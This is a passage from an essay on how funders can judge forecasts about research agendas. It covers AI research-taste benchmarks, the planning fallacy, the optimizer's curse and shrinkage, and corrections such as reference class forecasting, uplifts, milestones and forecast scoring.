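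The human figure of 77% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before any discussion or filtering. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, but more came from different views about what would work or what mattered. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the paper's schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals.

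Most importantly, nobody has carried out the proposals, so when a model disagreed with the researchers, either could have been right. The test measures whether a model could stand in for these researchers, which would be useful, but it can't show whether the model or the researchers judge research well.

Other tests suggest that models are better at planning research than at deciding what to study. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight fixed problems in AI research and let them choose a series of experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt using less than half as much computing for its experiments, though the margin is uncertain. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to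 find better questions.

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models found the right broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. This method penalises good ideas that nobody pursued, so it partly measures how conventional a model is. *TastyBench* found that models also predicted poorly how quickly papers would gather citations. Researchers who ranked their own papers at ICML did better than chance at a similar task, so they probably know something about their work that a model can't learn from a summary.

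### Which judge for which question

It seems best to rely on outsiders to estimate how long research will take. The usual rate of delay predicted when trials would finish far better than the investigators' own forecasts did. Dreyfus was also more accurate about timing than the founders of AI, although he couldn't say when computers would succeed. But in a field that is speeding up, someone relying on past rates may expect progress too late. In that case, it makes sense to ask experts in the field what the technology will soon be able to do, and people who know the market or profession what will change as a result.

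For a single trial or experiment, several specialists from outside the project are probably the best judges, because they seem to rank projects about as well as insiders do and are better calibrated. They should not all come from the narrow area that already relies on the result. If there are hundreds of similar past projects, an evaluator with a fixed checklist and a known track record is better still. Researchers are still useful judges of which of their own projects is strongest, especially where outside reviewers often disagree, as they do at machine learning conferences.

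None of these judges has a good record of predicting whether an unproven approach will ever work. Dreyfus, Lighthill and the officials who reviewed laser fusion in 2016 saw real problems but underestimated what later researchers could do. But these cases are famous partly because the approaches survived, and critics who correctly dismissed a dead end get much less attention. Outside critics can still identify the specific obstacle that researchers must overcome, which is usually more useful than predicting that nobody will overcome it. AI models may soon be good at checking whether a proposed experiment would show if that obstacle can be overcome, but they have not yet proved reliable enough to have much influence over which agenda to fund.

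## Why self-forecasts run high

Researchers usually know more about their own projects than outside experts do, yet their probabilities are often less accurate, so lack of information can't be the main reason that self-forecasts run high. There are four other explanations, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Why forecasts run high | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
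| Judgment | People picture their plan and ignore how earlier plans went | Even private forecasts of routine tasks are too optimistic |
| Selection | Researchers and funders choose the agendas they overrate | Rejected agendas turn out better than estimated |
| Incentives | Promises bring money and staff | Public forecasts are higher than private ones |
| Commitment | People defend work they have already started | The same person becomes more optimistic after starting |

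### Judgment

The best evidence on judgment comes from experiments on the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. The average forecast was 33.9 days, but the average actual time was 55.5 days, excluding four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 30% finished by the date they had forecast, and about half missed even the date they gave for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could. But the forecasts were much better at predicting which theses would take longer (the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.77) than at predicting how long each would take.

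A second study covered everyday tasks. Students were 74% sure on average that they would finish their academic work by the time they named, but they finished only 37% of it by then. The researchers told some students in advance that the forecasts would be checked for accuracy, but this made no difference.

In a third study, students thought aloud while making their forecasts. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about their plans for the work, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about possible problems. Most could remember finishing something late, but the reasons they gave sounded more temporary and specific to the occasion than those they gave for a friend's lateness. Similarly, fusion researchers who blame past delays on Congress can leave those delays out of their next forecast.

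Buehler and colleagues then tested whether people forecast better when they think about their past record. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Some students first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar work. Others did the same, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual pattern and described a plausible way they could end up finishing at that time. In a fifth study, observers forecast when students from the first group would finish.

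| Forecaster | Forecast (days) | Actual (days) | Average error in either direction (days) | Finished by forecast time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students given no special instructions | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Students who recalled their record | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Students who applied it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Observers | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68% |

Recalling their past record did almost nothing by itself to reduce the students' optimism. Applying that record to the new task removed the optimism bias, but the forecasts missed by as much as before because some students were now too pessimistic. It's also unclear whether the record itself removed the bias, since imagining any slower course of events might have had the same effect.

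The observers' forecasts were too pessimistic by 1.7 days, a slightly larger error than the students made by being too optimistic. Of the observers, 48% mentioned the students' past record, compared with 2% of the students. The record was misleading here because the students finished the assignment earlier than they said they usually finished such work. Outsiders therefore seem to make a different error from insiders, and whose forecast is better depends on how closely the new task resembles the old ones.

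Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, distinguish the *inside view*, which forecasts from the plan for the project, from the *outside view*, which forecasts from what happened to similar projects. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints their best-known example. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year's work, every member wrote down how long it would take to finish a draft, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had given up, that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and that this team was slightly below average. The team finished some eight years later.

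The expert already knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate, but he didn't use the right reference class. The example is weaker evidence that outside views are accurate, because Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the forecast "was surely a fluke".

Most agendas last much longer than a student assignment, and researchers have far more at stake. But *Backward planning* reviews later studies that found the same bias in many kinds of personal, academic and paid work. The bias may also be worse in teams. *The Psychologist* reports an experiment in which people who estimated times together thought more about their skills and their team-mates' abilities, and made more optimistic forecasts.

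This explanation accounts for overoptimism about dates better than overoptimism about feasibility. A plan gives a researcher a detailed schedule to picture, but much less information about whether the research will work. The investigators in Benjamin and colleagues' study were far more overoptimistic about finishing on time than about getting positive results, which is roughly what we would expect if planning errors mainly affect timing.

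### Selection

Forecasts can also be too high when nobody's judgment is biased. Suppose a funder compares three equally good agendas, and its estimate of each is as likely to be too high as too low. The funder picks the agenda with the highest estimate, which is probably one it overestimated. If the errors have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1, the chosen agenda will fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 agendas, the average shortfall is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

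Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, and it works much like the winner's curse in auctions. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, describes companies bidding for a contract, where the lowest bidder wins but has probably underestimated the cost and so will probably lose money.

The effect shrinks only slowly as the true differences between options grow. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three options where the gap between one option and the next is as large as the typical error. The decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler had originally put that figure at 0.22. The original figures appear to compare the winning estimate with the value of the best option, when they should have compared it with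 the value of the option chosen. *Valuing Winners* (2026) lists both measures as definitions of the winner's curse in current use. A funder should care about the second, because it will receive the results of the agenda it picked.

To correct an estimate for selection, we need to know how much agendas differ in true merit and how large the errors are. If both follow a bell curve, then

expected merit = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (e − m)

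where e is the estimate, m is the average merit of all the agendas, τ is the standard deviation of their true merit and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, give the same formula for an average of zero. Statisticians call the correction *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate towards the average.

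If merit and error vary equally, an agenda estimated at two units above average is on average only one unit above. Excellent agendas are rare and ordinary ones are common, so an estimate of +2 is more likely to be an overestimate of a fairly ordinary agenda than an underestimate of a superb one.

Shrinkage can also change which agenda looks best. Suppose merit has a standard deviation of 1. A well-understood agenda has an estimate of +2 and a typical error of 1. A more speculative one has an estimate of +3 and a typical error of 2. The first estimate shrinks to +1 and the second to +0.6.

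The formula's accuracy depends on the numbers put into it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments and kept those with significant results. The shrunken estimates were right on average even after this selection, but the simulation had used the correct distribution of true effects. Nobody knows the distribution of true merit among research agendas. If the spread of true merit (τ) were three times that of the errors (σ), an estimate of +2 would shrink only to +1.8.

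Selection often begins before researchers apply for funding, because they tend to build agendas on striking first results. Chance tends to exaggerate such results, as it does in small drug trials, and van Zwet and Cator proved that the exaggeration is worse when a study has less power. By their formula, a statistically significant result is on average about 1.13 times the true effect when a study has 80% power, and about 2.5 times the true effect when it has 17% power.

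Self-selection can also raise forecasts, because researchers are more likely to join an agenda if they rate its chances highly. Suppose an agenda has a 20% chance of success, and 100 researchers give estimates spread evenly between 0% and 40%. Their average estimate is correct. But if only those who put the chance above 30% join, the agenda will have 25 members whose estimates average 35%. A survey of the people who know the agenda best will then produce a forecast 15 points too high. This effect may partly explain why researchers who work on general AI expect it sooner than their colleagues do.

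Selection depends partly on judgment, because researchers who shrank their own estimates properly before joining would not be too optimistic on average. It also can't explain the optimism of the thesis students, who all had to write a thesis, and it only partly explains the forecasts by conference authors. Random errors should make high forecasts too high and low forecasts too low. At NeurIPS the high forecasts were far too high, but the low ones were about right, which suggests that something else was pushing forecasts up.

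### Incentives

Sociologists who study expectations treat a public promise as an action that changes what other people do. Harro van Lente's 1993 thesis, *Promising Technology*, describes how a promise can become a requirement. Researchers say a technology will be possible, funders and companies plan for it, and the researchers then have to deliver it. Rivals join in because they can't risk being left behind. Moore's forecast for chips worked this way.

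*A Sociology of Expectations* (Nik Brown and Mike Michael, 2003) looks at how people remember earlier promises when they make new ones. Researchers have to explain why their last promise failed without making the next one less believable. The students who called their past lateness a one-off did something similar, but for researchers the explanation can also be worth money.

A researcher may make an inflated promise without believing it. In *Delusions of Success*, Flyvbjerg (2013) criticised Kahneman and Lovallo for underrating the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get projects started. He is best known for his research on large construction projects, whose promoters need political approval. In an earlier paper, *From Nobel Prize to project management*, he suggested that honest optimism better explains inflated forecasts when political or organisational pressure is low, and deliberate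 misrepresentation better explains them when it is high. Most research agendas probably face more of this pressure than a student's thesis but less than a new railway.

In the most direct test, Pezzo and colleagues (2006, *The social implications of planning*) had people forecast how long a task would take, either aloud to an experimenter they had already met or anonymously. Only the spoken forecasts were too optimistic. The anonymous forecasts also correlated more strongly with how long people actually took, so speaking aloud did more than shift everyone's forecast by the same amount.

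That result is hard to reconcile with the study in which telling students about the accuracy check made no difference. But those forecasts weren't anonymous, so the students may still have wanted to look efficient. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, which reviews earlier experiments, finds that paying people for accurate forecasts reduces the bias and paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. Funders usually do something closer to paying for speed, since they reward ambitious goals and rarely check the forecasts afterwards.

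Incentives can't be the whole explanation. Trial investigators and conference authors gave probabilities that were much too high even to researchers who had no money to offer and no say over their careers. The forecasters may have been repeating in private what they had often said in public, but if so, they had probably come to believe it.

Competition can also inflate promises without deliberate deception. If a funder backs the proposals that promise most, naturally optimistic researchers will win more grants than cautious ones, who will then leave the field or learn to write more optimistic proposals.

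### Commitment

Having already chosen may also make people more confident. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, asked 2,994 new American business owners about the odds of their own business succeeding, and then about the odds for "any business like yours".

| Answer | Own business | Similar businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average odds out of 10 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
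| At least 7 out of 10 | 81% | 39% |
| 10 out of 10 | 33% | 11% |

Earlier studies had found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. The owners had therefore slightly overestimated the odds for similar businesses and greatly overestimated their own. Owners with more education, experience or capital had good reason to be more hopeful than the rest, but these and other advantages together explained only about 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves.

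Cooper and colleagues attribute this to *post-decisional bolstering*, the tendency to exaggerate the attractions of an option after choosing it. Psychologists have observed it in people who have just accepted a job or bet on a horse. Most of the owners had put in at least $20,000 and were working 60 hours a week or more, so it would have been painful to admit that the business might fail.

The survey is good evidence of overconfidence but weak evidence of what caused it. The researchers questioned the owners only once, after they had started their businesses, so nobody knows whether their confidence had risen. Selection would produce the same answers, because people who doubted their chances would not have started a business. If confidence grew with investment, we might also expect owners of older firms to be more optimistic, but new owners were as optimistic as those who had been in business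 for 16 months or more. The survey also left "succeeding" undefined, and some businesses change hands because they are worth buying rather than because they failed.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer ran a better test in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They gave people the same description of a project but told only some of them to imagine having already spent money on it. Those people rated its chance of success higher. Selection can't explain the difference, because the experimenters decided who got which version. But the project was imaginary, and a researcher who has spent twenty years on a real one has much more to lose by giving it up, including a reputation and perhaps a sense of identity.

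Commitment also helps explain why bad news has so little effect on people's plans. When Kahneman's colleagues heard the figures for other curriculum teams, they didn't dispute them, but nobody was willing to propose stopping, and the team carried on as if the conversation hadn't happened. About half of the Canadian inventors whom evaluators advised to stop also carried on.

Researchers who have invested a lot in an agenda do sometimes change their minds about it, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did about sparse autoencoders and Christiano did about debate. They had other work to turn to, which must make it easier to give up an agenda.

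Following researchers over time could separate the four explanations. A funder could privately ask a large group of researchers for the probability that an agenda will succeed before they choose what to work on, ask again two years later, and compare the answers with their grant proposals. Excessive optimism at the start would point to judgment if everyone shared it, including those who didn't join the agenda, and to selection if only those who later joined had it. If the probabilities rose over the two years without good results, that would suggest commitment. A gap between the private answers and the proposals would suggest incentives. Nobody seems to have run such a study.

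### The case for overconfident researchers

Some philosophers of science have argued that a field can benefit when its members aren't perfectly rational as individuals. Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) illustrates the basic problem with chemists who have two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. If they all choose the more promising method, nobody tries the other, even though the last few to join the popular method add very little to its chances of success.

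Take an invented field of ten researchers. If all ten work on approach A, it has a 60% chance of success. If eight work on A and two on approach B, A has a 58% chance and B has a 20% chance. Assuming the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (0.42 × 0.80) = 0.664, or about 66%

The field does better with two people on B, the worse approach. But a researcher who wants to use the method most likely to work will choose A, so the field benefits if two people wrongly believe that B is better.

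Kitcher showed that a desire for credit can have the same effect as a mistake. If one member of the first successful team wins a prize, and either team is equally likely to be first when both succeed, each researcher on A has about a 6.5% chance of the prize and each researcher on B about 7.1%, because B has so few researchers. An ambitious researcher with accurate beliefs would therefore be happy to work on B. Michael Strevens took this further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), arguing that science's habit of giving nearly all the credit to whoever is first helps divide researchers efficiently between approaches.

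In both models, researchers know each approach's chances and how those chances change as more people join. That is a large assumption for a field like fusion or AI alignment, where nobody can estimate the chances well. The researchers in these models divide up the work correctly because their beliefs are accurate, so neither model justifies overconfidence.

Kevin Zollman dropped that assumption in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his simulations, researchers don't know which of two methods is better. Each uses the one that looks better so far, based on their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. If the better method happens to give poor results early on, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Zollman's example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no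 bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers lost interest until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the early 1980s.

A field in Zollman's model can avoid this if its members share results less widely, or if they start with such strong opinions that a few bad results don't change their minds. Unreasonable confidence therefore helps in the model, but only if opinions differ, because a field whose members are all stubborn about the same method gains nothing. Members also have to change their minds eventually. When Zollman combined strong opinions with limited sharing, his researchers stayed divided for too long. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that sharing results less widely helps only when the problem is hard to learn about, for example when there are few researchers and the two methods are almost equally good.

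Cooper and colleagues suggest that optimism may help people work long hours and keep going after setbacks, which could raise their true chance of success. But if it raises that chance from 20% to 25%, a team that forecasts 80% is still badly wrong.

These arguments can excuse a researcher for persisting, but they don't give a funder reason to believe the researcher's forecast. In the example with two approaches, the field gains only because most of its members stay on A. Suppose the two people on B claim a 90% chance of success, and the funder believes them and moves everyone to B. If B's true chance of success is 25% even with all ten researchers working on it, the field's chance falls from 66% to 25%. A funder has to divide money between approaches, so it needs accurate probabilities even if the researchers are better off without them.

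A funder can knowingly back research that is unlikely to succeed, for the same reasons that a researcher can sensibly spend a career on it. If funders refuse to, researchers with unpopular ideas will have a strong reason to exaggerate their forecasts, because their approach might not survive otherwise.

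## Corrections that funders and research planners can apply

A funder can correct a self-forecast without knowing why it is too high. The simplest way is to start from how similar agendas turned out and adjust toward the researcher's own forecast only as far as the evidence justifies. Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman's outside view into *reference class forecasting*, a routine for large construction projects. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes this method as "cutting directly to outcomes".

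### Forecasting from past projects

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, sets out three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects, large enough for statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new one.
2. Work out how the results of those projects were distributed.
3. Decide where the new project belongs in that distribution.

Suppose a team promises a result in five years, and a funder finds records of 25 comparable programmes. The funder divides the time each programme took by the time its leaders had promised, then ranks the ratios from lowest to highest. Five programmes finished on time, the 13th took 1.8 times as long as promised, the 20th took three times as long, and the last five never finished. The new team then has about a 20% chance of finishing within five years, a 50% chance within nine and an 80% chance within fifteen. The funder has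 to keep the five abandoned programmes on the list, because leaving them out would make the forecasts too optimistic.

How much to add depends on how much risk the funder will accept. Flyvbjerg's early data on railways implied that planners should add 40% to a cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% for a 90% chance. But such figures can change a lot as more projects are added to the data. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) increased the number of railways from 46 to 355, and the addition needed for an even chance fell to 19%. The average can also be a poor guide to a single project. Half of the 5,303 computing projects in the same report cost no more than planned, yet the average overrun was 42% because a minority ran far over budget.

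The best evidence from research comes from the clinical trials that Benjamin and colleagues scored, where the base rate predicted on-time completion far better than the investigators did. Nearly all the other evidence comes from construction and engineering. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive but mixed results. In one comparison, the method beat two standard techniques, but only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Iceland's road authority had little reason to adopt the method because its own estimates were already fairly accurate.

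Most of the effort goes into collecting the records. Oxford Global Projects views the method favourably, but it holds Flyvbjerg's database and advises governments on using it, so it is partly judging its own agenda.

### The British Treasury's uplifts

In 2003 the UK government became the first to make reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects. Planners without good data of their own use standard percentages, called *uplifts*, from HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*.

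| Type of project | Add to time | Add to capital cost | Lowest cost uplift after managing risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 54% | 200% | 10% |

Planners start with the larger cost uplift, which is the average past error, not the worst case, and reduce it as they deal with particular risks. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), a £100 million civil engineering project starts with an uplift of £66 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. This raises the project's cost to £110 million and leaves £36 million of the uplift as contingency. An optimistic planner may also overestimate how many risks are under control,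 so the Treasury wants someone independent to check the evidence before anyone reduces an uplift.

Most research programmes would probably count as "equipment and development", which includes software and "leading edge projects". The uplift for that category would turn an estimate of ten years and £1 billion into about 15 years and £3 billion. Even that could be much too hopeful. The uplift would have moved ITER's expected date for first plasma from 2016 only to about 2022.

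The percentages come from a 2002 review of only 50 British projects, so none can be very precise. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells public bodies to use their own past forecast errors where they have them. It also tells them to reduce their estimates of benefits, but the standard table doesn't give a percentage for that reduction because the reviewers lacked the data. This is a serious gap for research funders, because the benefit is often their least certain estimate.

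### Whether the uplifts improved forecasts

Park compared the Treasury's 50 earlier projects with 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after 2003. The average overrun fell from 38% to 5%, and 62% of the later projects stayed within budget, against a target of 50%.

Much of that fall probably had other causes. Many of the earlier projects had nothing to do with transport. The Treasury's percentages also describe errors at the outline stage of a business case, whereas Park measured from the decision to build, when engineers have finished the design and costs are easier to predict. Park's second comparison is more useful because it uses 68 American projects whose planners had not used the method. Their average overrun was 7.7%. American budgets are supposed to include more contingency, and after adjusting for this, Park found that the British projects did about 12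 percentage points better. For roads alone, which were nearly 90% of the sample, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). The benefit is therefore more likely to be around 12 points than 33, and even 12 is uncertain.

An uplift corrects the average error of a class of projects but doesn't help planners tell the good projects from the bad ones. The later British projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. *Transport Appraisal Review*, by a panel advising the UK's Department for Transport, says such estimates "are of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects". That overstates the problem a little, since a correct average still helps a government set its total budget.

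Correcting a forecast matters more when a funder uses the corrected figure to choose projects. Jenkins and colleagues, whose work Cantarelli and colleagues summarise, studied 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting would have stopped some projects that lost money and some that were worth building, and the overall economic result would have been no better.

Britain's high-speed railway, HS2, is a popular counterexample to the standard uplifts, but the *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* says that HS2's planners had replaced them with their own detailed assessment of risks. A post on an LSE blog points out that HS2's costs went far beyond even the adjusted upper estimates, and recommends much larger uplifts for everyone. The overrun may be better evidence against letting a project opt out of the standard uplifts than against the uplifts themselves.

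### Agendas with no obvious reference class

Nobody has built a fusion power plant or aligned a superintelligent AI, so neither field has completed projects to consult. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to forecast the cost of fusion plants from other kinds of projects that were about as new and complicated. The same approach could work for alignment, for example by using past attempts to turn a new mathematical theory into an engineering method.

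People will disagree about which reference class to use, but the choice may not affect the funding decision. Suppose three reasonable classes give success rates of 2%, 5% and 15%. A funder who would support the agenda at anything above 1% can fund it, and one who needs at least 20% can turn it down. Only a funder whose threshold lies between 2% and 15% has to decide which class is best. Funders should choose the classes before hearing the holder's own probability, because it is easy to find a class that gives the answer they already want.

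A funder can also divide the agenda into parts. A fusion company, for example, has to construct a building, manufacture magnets, control a plasma and recycle tritium. The building and the magnets have plenty of precedents, so the funder can apply most of its doubt to the plasma and the tritium.

A reference class of 20 to 30 similar projects is too small to estimate a low success rate precisely. If one of 25 past agendas succeeded, the best estimate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to about 20%. Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 projects enough to be useful, and that may be true for estimating typical delays.

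Researchers often object that their agenda is too different from earlier ones to be compared with them. Flyvbjerg calls this *uniqueness bias*, and almost any researcher would find the objection convenient to believe. But it is sometimes right. Critics of reference class forecasting point out that past projects provide information only about the kinds of trouble they met. Past projects also provide no information about a new kind of help, such as AI that suddenly becomes good at proving theorems.

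### How much confidence should count

After choosing a base rate, a funder has to decide how far a researcher's confidence should change it. This depends on how often researchers whose agendas fail sound equally confident. In an invented example, 100 of 2,000 agendas succeeded, a base rate of 5%. Among the researchers, 95% of those who succeeded had voiced confidence, as had 80% of those who failed. Each researcher had also made one risky prediction along the way, which came true for 60% of the agendas that succeeded and 10% of those that failed.

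| What the funder learns | Agendas that succeed | Agendas that fail | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the base rate | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| The holder is confident | 95 | 1,520 | 5.9% |
| The holder has doubts | 5 | 380 | 1.3% |
| The risky prediction came true | 60 | 190 | 24% |
| The risky prediction failed | 40 | 1,710 | 2.3% |

Confidence raises the chance of success only from 5% to 5.9%, because 1,520 of the 1,615 confident holders go on to fail. The successful prediction raises it to 24%. Statisticians summarise the strength of such evidence with the *likelihood ratio*, which is how common it is among successes divided by how common it is among failures:

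odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, for confidence and 0.60/0.10, or 6, for the risky prediction. Multiplying the original odds by 6 gives 6 to 19, or a 24% chance.

In this example, a researcher's doubt is more informative than confidence, because it cuts the chance of success to about a quarter of the base rate. But if a funder acts on doubts, researchers will soon stop reporting them.

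A successful prediction is strong evidence for an approach only if it would probably have failed had the approach been wrong. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss was strong evidence because the company recorded it early and the trend could easily have broken. The 38 theorems that Newell and Simon's program proved were much weaker evidence than they seemed, since a program that could never handle hard problems might have proved them too. The funder also needs to know about the predictions that failed, because a researcher who makes ten and mentions only the best one has provided very little evidence.

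Nobody has measured these percentages for long research agendas, and the answer depends on them. If only 40% of holders whose agendas failed had sounded confident, a holder's confidence would raise the estimated chance of success to 11%. Clinical investigators' probability estimates helped to separate good trials from bad ones, so ignoring holders altogether would be a mistake. Researchers also rank their own projects more reliably than they estimate the chances of success. Asking for a ranking takes little effort and helps to decide which part of an agenda to fund first, but it can't show whether even the top-ranked part is worth the money.

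### Dates need a larger correction, usually

Clinical investigators, the founders of AI and the leaders of laser fusion were all much more wrong about dates than about whether their work would succeed. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, reports that GiveWell's researchers and the organisations it supports were also often too optimistic about timelines, including those for GiveWell's own analyses.

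That is good evidence for correcting predicted dates heavily, but weaker evidence for leaving feasibility judgments uncorrected. AI and laser fusion are famous partly because they eventually worked, and only five of the 101 promising medical findings led to a licensed treatment. In construction, forecasts of dates are about as inaccurate as forecasts of cost and benefit. Oxford Global Projects found that railways on average took 28% longer than planned, cost 30% more and delivered 25% less benefit.

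It therefore makes sense to correct estimates of time and feasibility differently. The funder can multiply the promised time by the usual ratio of actual to promised time in the reference class, and estimate feasibility from the base rate and the evidence about the particular agenda. In a field that is speeding up, recent projects are a better guide than older ones, even if there are only a few.

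### Milestones and stopping rules

Paying for an agenda in stages lets a funder get strong evidence about it before spending most of the money. Suppose each of the invented agendas costs $100 million, and testing its risky prediction uses the first $10 million. A funder who pays for every agenda in full spends $100 million for a 5% chance of success, or $2 billion per success. A funder who stops whenever the prediction fails spends the other $90 million only 12.5% of the time, so the average cost is $21.25 million for a 3% chance of success, or about $710 million per success.

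The saving is large, but the rule also ends 40 of the 100 agendas that would have succeeded. In the 1990s, it might well have ended research on messenger RNA. The rule can still be worth using, because the money it saves can pay for other agendas, but a funder should know roughly how many successes it is giving up.

The best-known evidence that strict review helps comes from the drug company AstraZeneca. After studying why its projects from 2005 to 2010 had failed, the company began asking whether each project had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Its managers had previously rewarded teams for the number of drugs they moved forward. In 2018 the company's researchers reported that the share of drug candidates that got through Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

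Such a large rise is impressive, especially as Phase I success rates across the industry were falling. But AstraZeneca was evaluating its own reform, without a control group, and changed many other things in those years. One of its questions, whether the target has some genetic link to the disease, does look like a strong predictor. Among the earlier projects, 73% of those with such a link were still active or had succeeded in Phase II, compared with 43% of the others.

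The US Department of Energy's milestone-based fusion programme pays companies in instalments, only after they reach agreed milestones, instead of relying on internal review. In 2023 it chose eight companies and committed $46 million. Because payment comes after each milestone, a company that falls behind has mostly spent its investors' money. It is too early to know whether the programme will produce a power plant. Some of the first milestones were designs and technical plans, which a company can complete without showing that its plasma will behave as expected.

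The programme was modelled on NASA's scheme for private cargo flights to the space station, which has a longer track record. In 2007 NASA ended its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler after the company failed to raise the private money it had promised. NASA had paid it about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and gave most of the rest to another company, Orbital Sciences. SpaceX reached the station in 2012 and Orbital in 2013, both later than planned. Because rockets already existed, NASA could specify exactly what would count as success, which funders of more basic research usually can't do.

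A milestone needs a date, a number and a named judge from outside the team, or the team can reword it after missing it, as some fusion companies have done. The stopping rule should also be in writing before work begins, for example "Funding ends if the outside laboratory can't reproduce the effect by June 2029." "We will review progress after three years" is not a stopping rule, because a committed team can nearly always find some progress to report.

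Strict milestones favour companies with enough money to wait for payment, and they encourage researchers to choose goals they know they can meet. If every team reaches its milestones, funders learn as little from the results as they do when every team says it is confident.

### Keeping score of the funder's own forecasts

Funders are not neutral either, since they chose the agendas they support and have to defend those choices. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, asks its staff to estimate the probability of specific outcomes after a grant. A typical forecast might give a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in two more countries by a certain date.

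*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that the staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 743 had come due and been scored. The average Brier score was 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have received by forecasting 50% every time.

Prieto gives the forecasts' resolution as 0.037. The formula for splitting a Brier score implies that their miscalibration must have been only about 0.004. Open Philanthropy's staff were much better calibrated than the clinical investigators were about positive results, but worse at telling successes from failures. Prieto suggests that the staff could probably improve only by spending much longer on each forecast than the seconds or minutes that most took.

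The staff did worst when they were nearly certain. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them. Their lowest forecasts were too low, averaging 6% for events that happened 12% of the time. GiveWell found the same pattern in 198 forecasts. Events given an average chance of 17% happened 25% of the time, and those given more than 50% happened less often than forecast. A funder that finds this pattern in its own record can move its extreme forecasts towards the middle.

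These scores may overstate the forecasters' accuracy. At Open Philanthropy the person who made a forecast usually also judged whether it had come true, and hundreds of forecasts that were due had not yet been scored. Most forecasts also concerned the next few years of a grant, so they don't test whether staff can recognise an agenda that will succeed in twenty years. Scoring forecasts is still one of the easiest corrections to make. It would work better if someone other than the forecaster did the scoring, and if funders also made forecasts for the proposals they rejected. Without forecasts for rejected proposals, funders can't find out whether they are turning down the wrong agendas.

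### When a 5% chance is worth funding

An agenda that will probably fail can still be a good use of money. If success would be worth $10 billion and the work costs $100 million, a 5% chance has an expected value of

0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million

which is five times the cost. The grant would still break even if the chance were only 1%. The National Audit Office's *Over-optimism in government projects* (2013) makes the same general point, that realistic estimates do not mean government should "shy away from doing innovative and risky things".

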